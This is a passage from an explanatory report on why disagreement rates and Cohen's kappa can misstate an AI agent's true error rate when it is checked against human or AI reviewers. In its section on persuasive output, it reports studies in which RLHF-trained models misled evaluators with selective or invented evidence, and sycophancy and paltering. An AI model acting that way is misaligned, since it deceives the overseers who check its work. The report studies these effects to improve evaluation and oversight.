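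Dividing by 0.68 gives the true share of good patches only if maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accepted one in ten bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would imply that 41% of the patches were good. The 68% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so the corrected value for a raw score of 34% could be anywhere from 43% to 63%.

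### What researchers found when they rechecked disagreements

Another way to find out who was wrong is to look again at the cases on which the human and the model differed. Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, did this for a task in which language models had to decide whether a sentence argued for a position, argued against it or made no argument. The reference labels came from crowd workers, seven of whom had read each sentence. The researchers took 200 sentences about the minimum wage and reread every one that OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o had labelled differently from the crowd workers:

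| | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in 200 sentences | 35 | 31 |
| Only the annotators wrong | 10 | 13 |
| Only the model wrong | 21 | 17 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 4 | 1 |

The annotators were therefore wrong in 28.6% of the disagreements counted as o3-mini's errors and 41.9% of those counted as GPT-4o's. These cases make up 5% and 6.5% of all 200 sentences. GPT-4o's share was higher because it chose "no argument" more often, and many of the sentences did not clearly support either side when read without the surrounding discussion.

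Counting these cases in the models' favour would raise o3-mini's accuracy from 82.5% to 87.5% and GPT-4o's from 84.5% to 91%. Pietroń and colleagues call that conclusion premature because they did not recheck the sentences on which the models and annotators agreed. Still, if their rereading is correct, the disagreement rate overstated each model's error unless shared mistakes were fairly common, making up at least 10 of the 165 agreements for o3-mini and at least 13 of the 169 for GPT-4o.

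A physician's review in one medical study suggests that the human was often right even when every AI judge disagreed. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), six medical experts marked AI-written answers to open-ended exam questions. A senior physician then reviewed 74 answers on which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven AI judges, and excluded three because the official answer contradicted current medical knowledge.

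The physician sorted the other 71 by likely cause of disagreement and did not count how often each side was right. But in some categories the humans seem to have been right. Twenty of the answers addressed a valid reading of the question that the answer key had not anticipated. The human experts accepted 19 of them, so all seven AI judges had rejected those 19. Another 14 answers contained the expected information plus a defect in material that the question had not asked for. The experts rejected all 14, while the AI judges accepted them. It is harder to say who was right about the ten answers with misspelled or wrongly written medical terms, nine of which the experts rejected, because whether a spelling mistake makes an answer wrong depends on what the marks are for.

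One expert accounted for 28 of the 71 cases, but only about a fifth of all the experts' markings. Lasik and colleagues had already excluded this expert's markings from their main analysis because they differed from the other experts' on a set of control answers. However, 13 of the 28 cases involved a valid alternative reading of the question, and the expert had accepted the answer in 12 of them. Removing an unusual reviewer will often lower the disagreement rate, but it may also discard correct decisions.

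### Language models and sitting judges

Legal experiments can compare AI models with highly qualified humans on questions that have a formally correct answer. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. They randomly varied which law applied, whether that law was a strict rule or a flexible standard, and which party was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions. Some judges were supposed to apply a modern standard, which uses the law of the place with the "most significant relationship" to the case. In a blog post about the experiment, Spamann and Klerman (2023) added that these judges tended instead to follow an older rule, which uses the law of the place where the accident happened.

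Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, later tested language models on the same kind of problem. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture he gave in April 2026, the models applied the governing rules consistently and without mistake, while the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors. If the formal rule defines the right answer, this matches the bottom row of the table above, where the agent makes no errors and the judges' errors account for all of the disagreement.

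Posner doubts that the formal rule always defines the right answer, partly because of an experiment in which 31 federal judges heard a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reported a 45 percent difference between the rates at which the judges upheld the convictions of a sympathetic and an unsympathetic defendant, while precedent had no detectable effect. When Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025), precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. Posner points out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asks whether anyone would want them as judges. If good judging includes some discretion, part of what the experiments count as human error is judges doing their job properly, and the model's perfect consistency is partly a fault.

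Asking reviewers to explain why they overruled the agent may not help much to settle such questions. In the war crimes experiment, the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics, although those characteristics had affected the outcome.

Other legal research has found the models clearly at fault. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and judges marked their work. Factual correctness averaged 72% across the models, but the accuracy of their legal reasoning was below 40%. The judges described some of the mistakes as "cardinal errors" and said of one model's work that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A hurried reviewer might well have agreed with that work, so a low disagreement rate would have understated the model's errors.

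### Questions with several defensible answers

Some disagreements, like the one over the ambiguous registry match described earlier, involve no error by either side. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that rate the output of other AI systems. It uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where the criteria allow more than one reasonable interpretation, so a careful rater could consider several ratings correct. Most evaluations still require raters to choose exactly one. A human and a model that find the same two ratings acceptable may then choose differently, and the evaluation records a disagreement caused by the forced choice.

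An agent and a reviewer with different habits can disagree often even when neither is wrong. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 refund requests fall into a gap in the company's policy, where either paying or refusing is acceptable. The agent refuses 80% of these requests and the reviewer, deciding independently, refuses 30%. They will disagree on 62% of the 200 requests, or 124. Even if both decide the other 800 correctly, the overall disagreement rate is 12.4%.

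Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for a *response set*, meaning every answer they consider reasonable. An agent's decision then counts as a disagreement only if it falls outside the set. In experiments with eleven rating tasks and nine commercial models, they found that an evaluator who relied on single forced choices could select a model that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets. The method depends on reviewers using it honestly, because a reviewer who marks both answers to avoid a difficult decision will hide an agent error if only one was right.

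A case can also have one right answer that nobody can determine from the information available. A skin lesion either is or isn't cancer, but a photograph may not show which. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this *inherent uncertainty* from mistakes by the people who label the cases. More or better-trained dermatologists would reduce the labelling mistakes but could not add information to the photograph. The two are often hard to tell apart because both appear as disagreement among the dermatologists.

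In a study of skin conditions, Stutz and colleagues found that ignoring uncertainty about the correct diagnosis led to severe overestimates of the AI's performance. The usual method combines several dermatologists' opinions into one leading diagnosis and treats it as certain, so the AI gets full credit for matching that diagnosis even when it is doubtful. The AI's measured performance changed by several percentage points depending on how reliable the researchers assumed the dermatologists to be.

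## When do the agent and the human make the same mistake?

If an agent repeats more than half of the human reviewer's mistakes, the disagreement rate falls below the agent's true error rate. The two may share so many mistakes because the agent learned from human judgements, mistakes included. The reviewer may also see the agent's answer first and move towards it, find its output persuasive, or approve it out of habit. The agent and the reviewer may also lack the same information or find the same cases hard.

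### An agent trained on human judgements

Agents trained on human decisions learn some human mistakes more readily than others. If reviewers have misread a rule in the same way for years, an agent trained on their past decisions will learn the misreading. Their momentary slips follow no pattern, so the agent can learn little from them. Suppose reviewers get 80 of 1,000 cases wrong, 50 because of a misread rule and 30 through slips. An agent that applies the rule as they do, and makes no other mistakes, agrees with them on the 50 misread cases and is wrong each time. It disagrees with them only on the 30 slips, where it is right. The disagreement rate is therefore 3%, while the agent's error rate is 5%.

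Language models have picked up at least one human bias from people's ratings of their answers. Developers often train them by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers train the first model to score well with the reward model. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in an Anthropic dataset were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training strengthens the tendency to agree with the user, measured by how often a model endorses a false belief implied by the prompt. If a case file includes the reviewer's own opinion,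 for example in a note on an insurance claim, an agent with this tendency might copy the reviewer's mistake and distort the comparison. A blind comparison therefore has to hide each side's answer from the other.

An organisation can also fit an agent to its reviewers without training it. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that a team fits the system to its judge when it tries many prompts and keeps the one the judge scores highest. They are writing about AI judges of clinical text, but choosing prompts by a human judge's scores would have the same effect.

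The labels that developers use to train a model often also serve to score it. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how far the choice of labels can change a result. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students, none with medical training, looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. They did this twice, four weeks apart, once alone and once with an AI classifier that had learned from the labels in a public repository. The researchers scored the students against the repository's labels and then against a panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents, who rated the images without seeing those labels or the AI's predictions. The panel judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate, so the main analysis left them out:

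| Students scored against | Images | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| Radiologist panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% |

The gain of 4.9 percentage points was statistically significant. The gain of 2.4 points was not, although a secondary test found a small effect. Leaving out the 23 indeterminate images explains part of the change, because the gain on the other 27 was not significant under the repository's labels either. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the indeterminate images, where the AI steered students towards the repository's label and the panel could not say whether that label was right. When the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the indeterminate ones as either all healthy or all diseased, the gain was again not significant.

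Baltay and colleagues looked for signs that the classifier had inherited the repository's mistakes and found none. The classifier matched the repository's labels 61% of the time on the 28 images where the panel disagreed with the repository, compared with 82% on the other images. They attribute the inflated benefit to the scoring instead. The panel's members often disagreed with one another, so it is unclear which set of labels is better. Still, a shared mistake can be scored as correct. On two images, the repository and the classifier both labelled the knees healthy, but the panel found osteoarthritis. Students agreed with the classifier on these images 51 times, and each time, scoring against the repository's labels counted a missed diagnosis as a correct answer.

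### A judge who sees the agent's answer first

Medical researchers speak of *incorporation bias* when the result of the test under evaluation forms part of the reference standard. The test is then partly compared with itself, which makes it look more accurate. An approval design has a similar flaw if the reviewer starts from the agent's answer. (Medicine has a separate term, *review bias*, for a reference reader who merely knows the test result, but this also tends to raise agreement.)

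*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much this can inflate a model's score. The study recruited 410 online workers to label quotes from community discussions by theme, with five people per quote and a majority vote on each label. In the main experiment, some workers labelled 200 quotes about COVID-19 on their own, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when workers hadn't seen them and between 81% and 87% when they had, depending on how the interface displayed them. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of its labels that were correct, was 0.47 against the unaided workers and 0.79 for the same GPT-4 labels against workers who had seen them.

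Inattention does not seem to explain the result, since workers with suggestions took no less time than the others and failed comprehension checks about as often. The true score is not necessarily 0.47, because the themes are partly a matter of interpretation and a suggestion may have helped a worker notice something they had missed. But an organisation that had only the second figure could not tell how much of it came from the suggestions.

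When a question has a right answer, researchers can measure how often wrong suggestions mislead people. They call the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

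Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI reported aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of readings unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable in both conditions. With only 30 readings per group in each condition, the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

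Training people to use AI critically may not be enough to stop them from repeating its mistakes. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians with AI training could choose whether to consult a language model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the control group and 14 percentage points lower among physicians whose model gave some wrong advice. The control group received error-free advice, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, cited in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did have a baseline and found that wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it.

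A reviewer can also read a case correctly and still defer to the AI about what to do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, residents were shown some wrong AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. If a sample included only their management decisions, these cases would count as agreement with the AI.

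When human judges move towards the agent's answer, the disagreement rate falls whether or not the agent is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography students' accuracy rose 13.0 points after correct AI feedback and fell 9.6 points after incorrect feedback. A fall in disagreement therefore combines human errors that were corrected with agent errors that the humans adopted. Neither changes the agent's own error rate.

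Some studies do not find that people defer to AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers' decisions after a first reading by an AI or by a human. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had done that reading. This is evidence that the second readers did not place special trust in the AI, though they may still have deferred to the first reading, whatever its source. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a clinical trial, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians with and without a chatbot's assessment. However, the analysis looked for a general influence on the notes and did not separately examine cases where the chatbot was wrong.

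If an organisation trains a new agent on decisions that reviewers made after seeing the old agent's answers, the new agent can learn the mistakes they deferred to. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people who check AI suggestions, warns that the flawed suggestions they accept become embedded in the next generation of models. The new agent learns these mistakes as human judgements, and comparing it with the same reviewers may not reveal them.

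### Output that persuades the judge

An agent often gives reasons with its answer, and those reasons can convince a reviewer who would have rejected the answer alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

RLHF encourages a model to produce convincing output, because an answer that looks right to a rater earns the same reward as one that is right. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. On a shopping-advice benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with literally true statements.

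The best-known experiment on whether such training misleads evaluators is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks with known answers. One was to answer questions about a long passage, with a supporting argument, and the other was to write short programs. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers compared evaluators' mistakes on output from before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they tried one reward model built for the task and another trained on general human preferences:

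| Task | Evaluator error, before → after | Wrong output approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF made the models barely more accurate, if at all. After training, the reading models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' own tests but was still partly wrong. Wen and colleagues call an approved wrong answer a false positive, but in this report it is a false negative, an error that the reviewer missed. With the general reward, evaluators rejected 53% of wrong answers before training and 30% afterwards, so the share of the model's errors that appeared as disagreements fell by almost half.

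Later work cast doubt on how the training had produced these models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model had not seen the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. When they reran the general-reward version with a newer model and full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, rerun the other two versions or dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

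The original researchers replied to a version of the same critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, in a response published with it. They said that cutting text short is common in training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model because real reviewers cannot check long documents in a limited time. The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, since a model that could find the right answer had much more to gain by giving it. But it doesn't overturn the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers from the trained models. If an agent learns to argue well for answers it can't verify, hurried reviewers will probably miss many of its errors.

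### Approval by habit

A reviewer who approves requests without reading them will approve the agent's mistakes even when its output isn't persuasive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most of those commands are probably safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they review some kinds of output more carefully, although plans also leave more room for differences of taste.

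To find out whether people were reading the permission requests, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

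The study's counts suggest that testers approved dangerous commands more out of habit than because the danger was hard to spot. They approved 95% of the dangerous commands that the automated check also missed, and 85% of those it caught. If they had been reading closely and missing only well-disguised dangers, the gap between these rates would have been much wider.

Suppose an agent in an approval design proposes 10,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous. Reviewers would reject 17 of the dangerous commands at the early-session rate, but only 5 at the late-session rate. The rejection rate would fall even though the agent hadn't changed. A manager could easily mistake this for improvement, especially under a promotion rule like the Digital Apprentice's, which requires the correction rate to decline.

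A better agent may make this problem worse. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of AI agents in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent. Tony Garcia, a security chief interviewed in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, describes reviewers who get used to approving an AI's code changes because they find perhaps 99% of them fine, and then approve the one they should question.

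### The same missing information and the same hard cases

An agent and a reviewer can make the same mistake without influencing each other. If the only sign that an invoice is fraudulent is in a database that neither can open, both will probably pay it. The shortened passages in Wen and colleagues' experiment put the model and its reward model in a similar position.

Omissions are especially easy for both the agent and the human to miss, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes up a medical visit and leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. They cite a test in which eight AI judge designs were good at spotting added or altered facts in such notes but little better than chance at noticing missing ones. Telling the judges to check for completeness did not help much. They did better when they checked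 each fact in the transcript against the note, which a human reviewer who reads only the note cannot do.

Disagreement understates the agent's error only if some cases are *misleading*, meaning that the agent is more likely to get them wrong than right. Difficulty alone is not enough. Suppose the agent and the reviewer both guess on the hard yes-or-no cases, and each is right half the time. Even if all their mistakes fall on those cases, the agent repeats only about half of the reviewer's mistakes, so the disagreement rate roughly equals the agent's error rate.

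The agent and the human reviewer can make many of the same mistakes even when only a small share of cases are misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are misleading, and the agent and the reviewer each get 70 of those wrong, along with 18 of the other 900. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each group. Each is wrong on 88 cases, and we would expect about 49 of those to be the same. The agent therefore repeats 56% of the reviewer's mistakes, and the disagreement rate is 7.7%, while the agent's true error rate is 8.8%.

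### When the reviewer is another AI model

Organisations increasingly use AI models to review other models' work. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may have learned from much of the same data as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

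Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges of the others. Each judge tended to overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared mistakes among newer models. Each model had to pick the better of two answers, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the models' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical mistakes. If two models have the same error rate e and an error correlation r, each repeats a share e + r(1 − e) of the other's mistakes. The last two columns below apply this formula to the average figures for each group, so they are approximate:

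| Judges and test | Error rate | Error correlation | Mistakes repeated | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, RewardBench | 34% | 0.20 | 47% | 36% |
| Three Gemini models, RewardBench | 13% | 0.42 | 50% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, RewardBench | 8% | 0.56 | 60% | 6% |
| The same three, PKU-SafeRLHF | 29% | 0.60 | 72% | 16% |

Open-weight models are those that anyone can download and run. RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF are sets of paired answers, with the preferred answer in each pair marked. In the bottom row, a company that used one of these models to check another would see them disagree on about 16% of cases, while the model being checked was wrong on 29%. Models from different companies also shared errors. On RewardBench, GPT, Claude and Grok all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

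These correlations may be somewhat too high. If the marked answer is wrong and two models both choose the better one, the calculation counts this as a shared mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among open-weight models, but wrong labels would matter more for models that err on only 8% of cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of AI judge. The possible causes it lists include disagreement among the human raters, shared training, overly literal reading and conventions missing from the instructions, but its data could not separate them.

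A much weaker reviewer shares fewer of the agent's mistakes, but its own mistakes make disagreement overstate the agent's error rate. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones. The open-weight models were wrong about a third of the time, so one of them would disagree with a leading model that had an 11% error rate on roughly 35% of cases.

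AI reviewers can also miss what a human would catch. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a system that supports decisions about children's care, in which AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. When the judges had to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89–100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe.

### What blind review removes

If reviewers decide each case before seeing anything from the agent, they can't move towards its answer, be persuaded by its reasons or approve it out of habit. They can still make the same mistakes as the agent if it learned them from human judgements, or if both the reviewers and the agent lack the same information or find the same cases misleading.

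Blinding is harder when the agent produces a piece of work rather than a decision. METR's maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, but they still had to read it, so they could accept a bad patch because it looked plausible. A fully blind comparison would require each maintainer to solve the problem without seeing the patch, and would need a way to compare the two solutions. That takes far more work than a review.

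For decisions, an easier way to measure reviewers' deference is to record their decisions before and after they see the agent's. In Baltay and colleagues' study, the students working with AI gave a diagnosis before seeing the classifier's answer and another afterwards. On the 27 images that the panel could classify, seeing the AI's answer led them to correct 61 wrong diagnoses and abandon 40 right ones. An organisation could use the first decisions to calculate the disagreement rate. Comparing them with the second would show how often reviewers change their minds, but only a trustworthy reference can show how often they were right to do so.

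Even with blinding, the agent and the reviewer can make the same mistake, and re-examining only their disagreements will never find it. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that auditors also review a random sample of agreements, without knowing the AI judge's verdict. But an auditor with the same training and the same file as the first reviewer will probably make the same mistake. For example, to find a fraudulent invoice that both the agent and the reviewer would pay, the auditor needs access to the supplier database.

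## Why can agreement be high while kappa is low?

When positive cases are rare, an agent and a reviewer who both pass nearly everything will agree on nearly every case, even if neither can recognise a positive one. *Kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is meant to correct for this. It measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, given how often each flags a case. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, call it the most commonly used index of agreement between two raters. But a perfect agent can still have a low kappa if its reviewer makes mistakes, and an agent that matches the reviewer on every case, including the mistakes, has the highest kappa possible.

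### Computing kappa step by step

Suppose a company has 10,000 supplier payments, of which 100 (1%) ought to be held. The reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and so holds 80 of the bad payments and 198 of the 9,900 good ones. The agent is perfect. It holds the 100 bad payments and nothing else:

| | Reviewer holds | Reviewer pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds | 80 | 20 | 100 |
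| Agent pays | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The agent and the reviewer agree on 80 + 9,702 payments, so the observed agreement, P_o, is 97.82%.

The next step is to work out how often they would agree if their decisions had nothing to do with each other. The agent holds 1% of payments and the reviewer holds 2.78%. Unrelated decisions at those rates would lead both to hold 1% × 2.78% = 0.03% of payments and both to pay 99% × 97.22% = 96.25%. The chance agreement, P_e, is the sum of the two, or 96.28%. Then

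kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (97.82 − 96.28) / (100 − 96.28) = 0.41.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* defines kappa as the amount by which agreement exceeds chance, divided by the most it could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 when two judges always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

The agent and the reviewer would have disagreed roughly 372 times if their decisions had been unrelated. They disagreed 218 times, which is 41% fewer, and the reviewer was wrong each time.

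### Three agents and one reviewer

We can compare the perfect agent with two others that decide the same payments. One approves every payment, and the other makes the same decisions as the reviewer, including the mistakes.

| | Perfect agent | Approves everything | Copy of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad payments missed | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Good payments held | 0 | 0 | 198 |
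| Agreement with reviewer | 97.8% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.41 | 0 | 1 |

Raw agreement barely separates the perfect agent from the one that does nothing. The gap is 60 payments in 10,000, or about three in a sample of 500, which could easily be luck. Kappa does separate them, but it is higher for the copy than for the perfect agent, even though the copy misses a fifth of the bad payments and holds 198 good ones. An organisation that chose among the three by either measure would choose the copy.

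The perfect agent appears to do worst on holds, the decisions that matter most. It holds only 80 of the 278 payments that the reviewer holds, or 29%. The other 198 are the reviewer's false alarms, which lower the agent's apparent sensitivity, as in the earlier invoice example.

The comparison doesn't show that the agent is perfect either. Suppose another agent holds 80 of the good payments that the reviewer wrongly held, plus 20 good payments that the reviewer paid. It would produce the same table and the same kappa of 0.41, but it would miss every bad payment.

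### The two paradoxes

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high if one of the two answers is rare. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this in 1990 as one of two puzzling features of kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate it with pairs of raters who agree on 85 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.70 if the raters agree on 40 positives and 45 negatives, but 0.32 if they agree on 80 positives and 5 negatives. Chance agreement in the second sample is 78% instead of 50%, which leaves much less room to do better than chance.

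Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two veterinary eye specialists who examined the same dogs for a defect that, if severe, should rule a dog out of breeding. The specialists agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (52 passes and 1 failure), but kappa was 0.18. They agreed on 57 of 58 right eyes, with a kappa of 0.91. The researchers then altered the left-eye data so that the 53 agreements were 27 passes and 26 failures. Kappa rose to 0.77, although the specialists still disagreed on 7 eyes.

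Failures were also uncommon among the right eyes, where the specialists agreed on only six. So a rare category does not make kappa low by itself, but it makes each disagreement lower kappa more. The left-eye kappa is also very unstable. It would have doubled to 0.35 if the specialists had agreed on one more failing eye.

The second paradox is that, at the same level of agreement, kappa can be higher for judges who flag at very different rates than for judges who flag at similar rates. In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, two raters call 60 and 70 of 100 cases positive; in another, they call 60 and 30 positive. Agreement is 60% both times, but kappa is 0.13 in the first example and 0.26 in the second. Most people would expect the opposite, since a large difference in rates suggests that the raters disagree about what counts as positive. Kappa is higher in the second example because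 raters with such different rates would agree less often by chance, 46% of the time instead of 54%.

This effect nearly disappears when positive cases are rare. If the agent and the reviewer had held payments at the same rate, 189 each with 80 in common, they would still have disagreed on 218 payments, and kappa would have been 0.412 instead of 0.415.

Different flagging rates also limit how high kappa can go, and in the payments example this effect is the larger one. The agent holds 100 payments and the reviewer holds 278, so they must disagree on at least 178. Kowalska and colleagues describe *maximum kappa*, the highest value that the two judges' totals allow, which is 0.52 here. To get above 0.52, the agent would have to hold more payments, and the extra ones would all be good because it already holds every bad one.

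### Why "substantial" agreement depends on prevalence

Researchers often translate kappa into words. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* describes the best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, on which a kappa up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a guideline. The left-eye kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on this scale but "poor" on two others that Kowalska and colleagues cite.

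A more serious problem is that the same pair of judges can earn different labels depending on how common positive cases are. The next table keeps the perfect agent and the same reviewer, and changes only the share of payments that are bad:

| Bad payments | Agreement | Kappa | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.0% | 0.78 | substantial |
| 20% | 94.4% | 0.82 | almost perfect |
| 10% | 96.2% | 0.79 | substantial |
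| 1% | 97.8% | 0.41 | moderate |
| 0.5% | 97.9% | 0.27 | fair |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.07 | slight |

The label for kappa ranges from "almost perfect" to "slight", even though the agent is never wrong and the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity never change. Raw agreement rises as bad payments become rarer, but kappa falls once their prevalence drops below about 20%. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (Thompson and Walter, 1988) discussed how strongly kappa depends on true prevalence.

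A company that requires "substantial" agreement before it gives an agent more autonomy would therefore reject a perfect agent if 1% of its payments were bad. It might accept the same agent, with the same reviewer, after testing on a sample with extra bad payments added. Comparing kappas between departments can also rank a worse agent above a better one. An agent that misses 30% of bad payments and wrongly holds 5% of good ones would have a kappa of 0.55 with this reviewer in a department where a fifth of payments are bad, assuming conditionally independent errors. The perfect agent has a kappa of 0.41 in a department where 1% are bad.

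### Adjusting kappa for rare cases

Statisticians have proposed several replacements. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin suggested a *prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa* (PABAK) in 1993, where "bias" means a difference between the two judges' flagging rates. It sets chance agreement at one half, whatever the judges' actual rates, which gives

PABAK = 2P_o − 1.

PABAK is the disagreement rate D in another form, 1 − 2D. It removes the paradoxes by discarding everything that kappa adds to raw agreement. In the payments example, PABAK is 0.96 for the perfect agent and 0.94 for the agent that approves everything. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting PABAK alongside kappa, but not as a substitute, because a large gap between the two suggests that kappa needs careful interpretation. Byrt and colleagues themselves advised reporting measures of prevalence and bias along with kappa.

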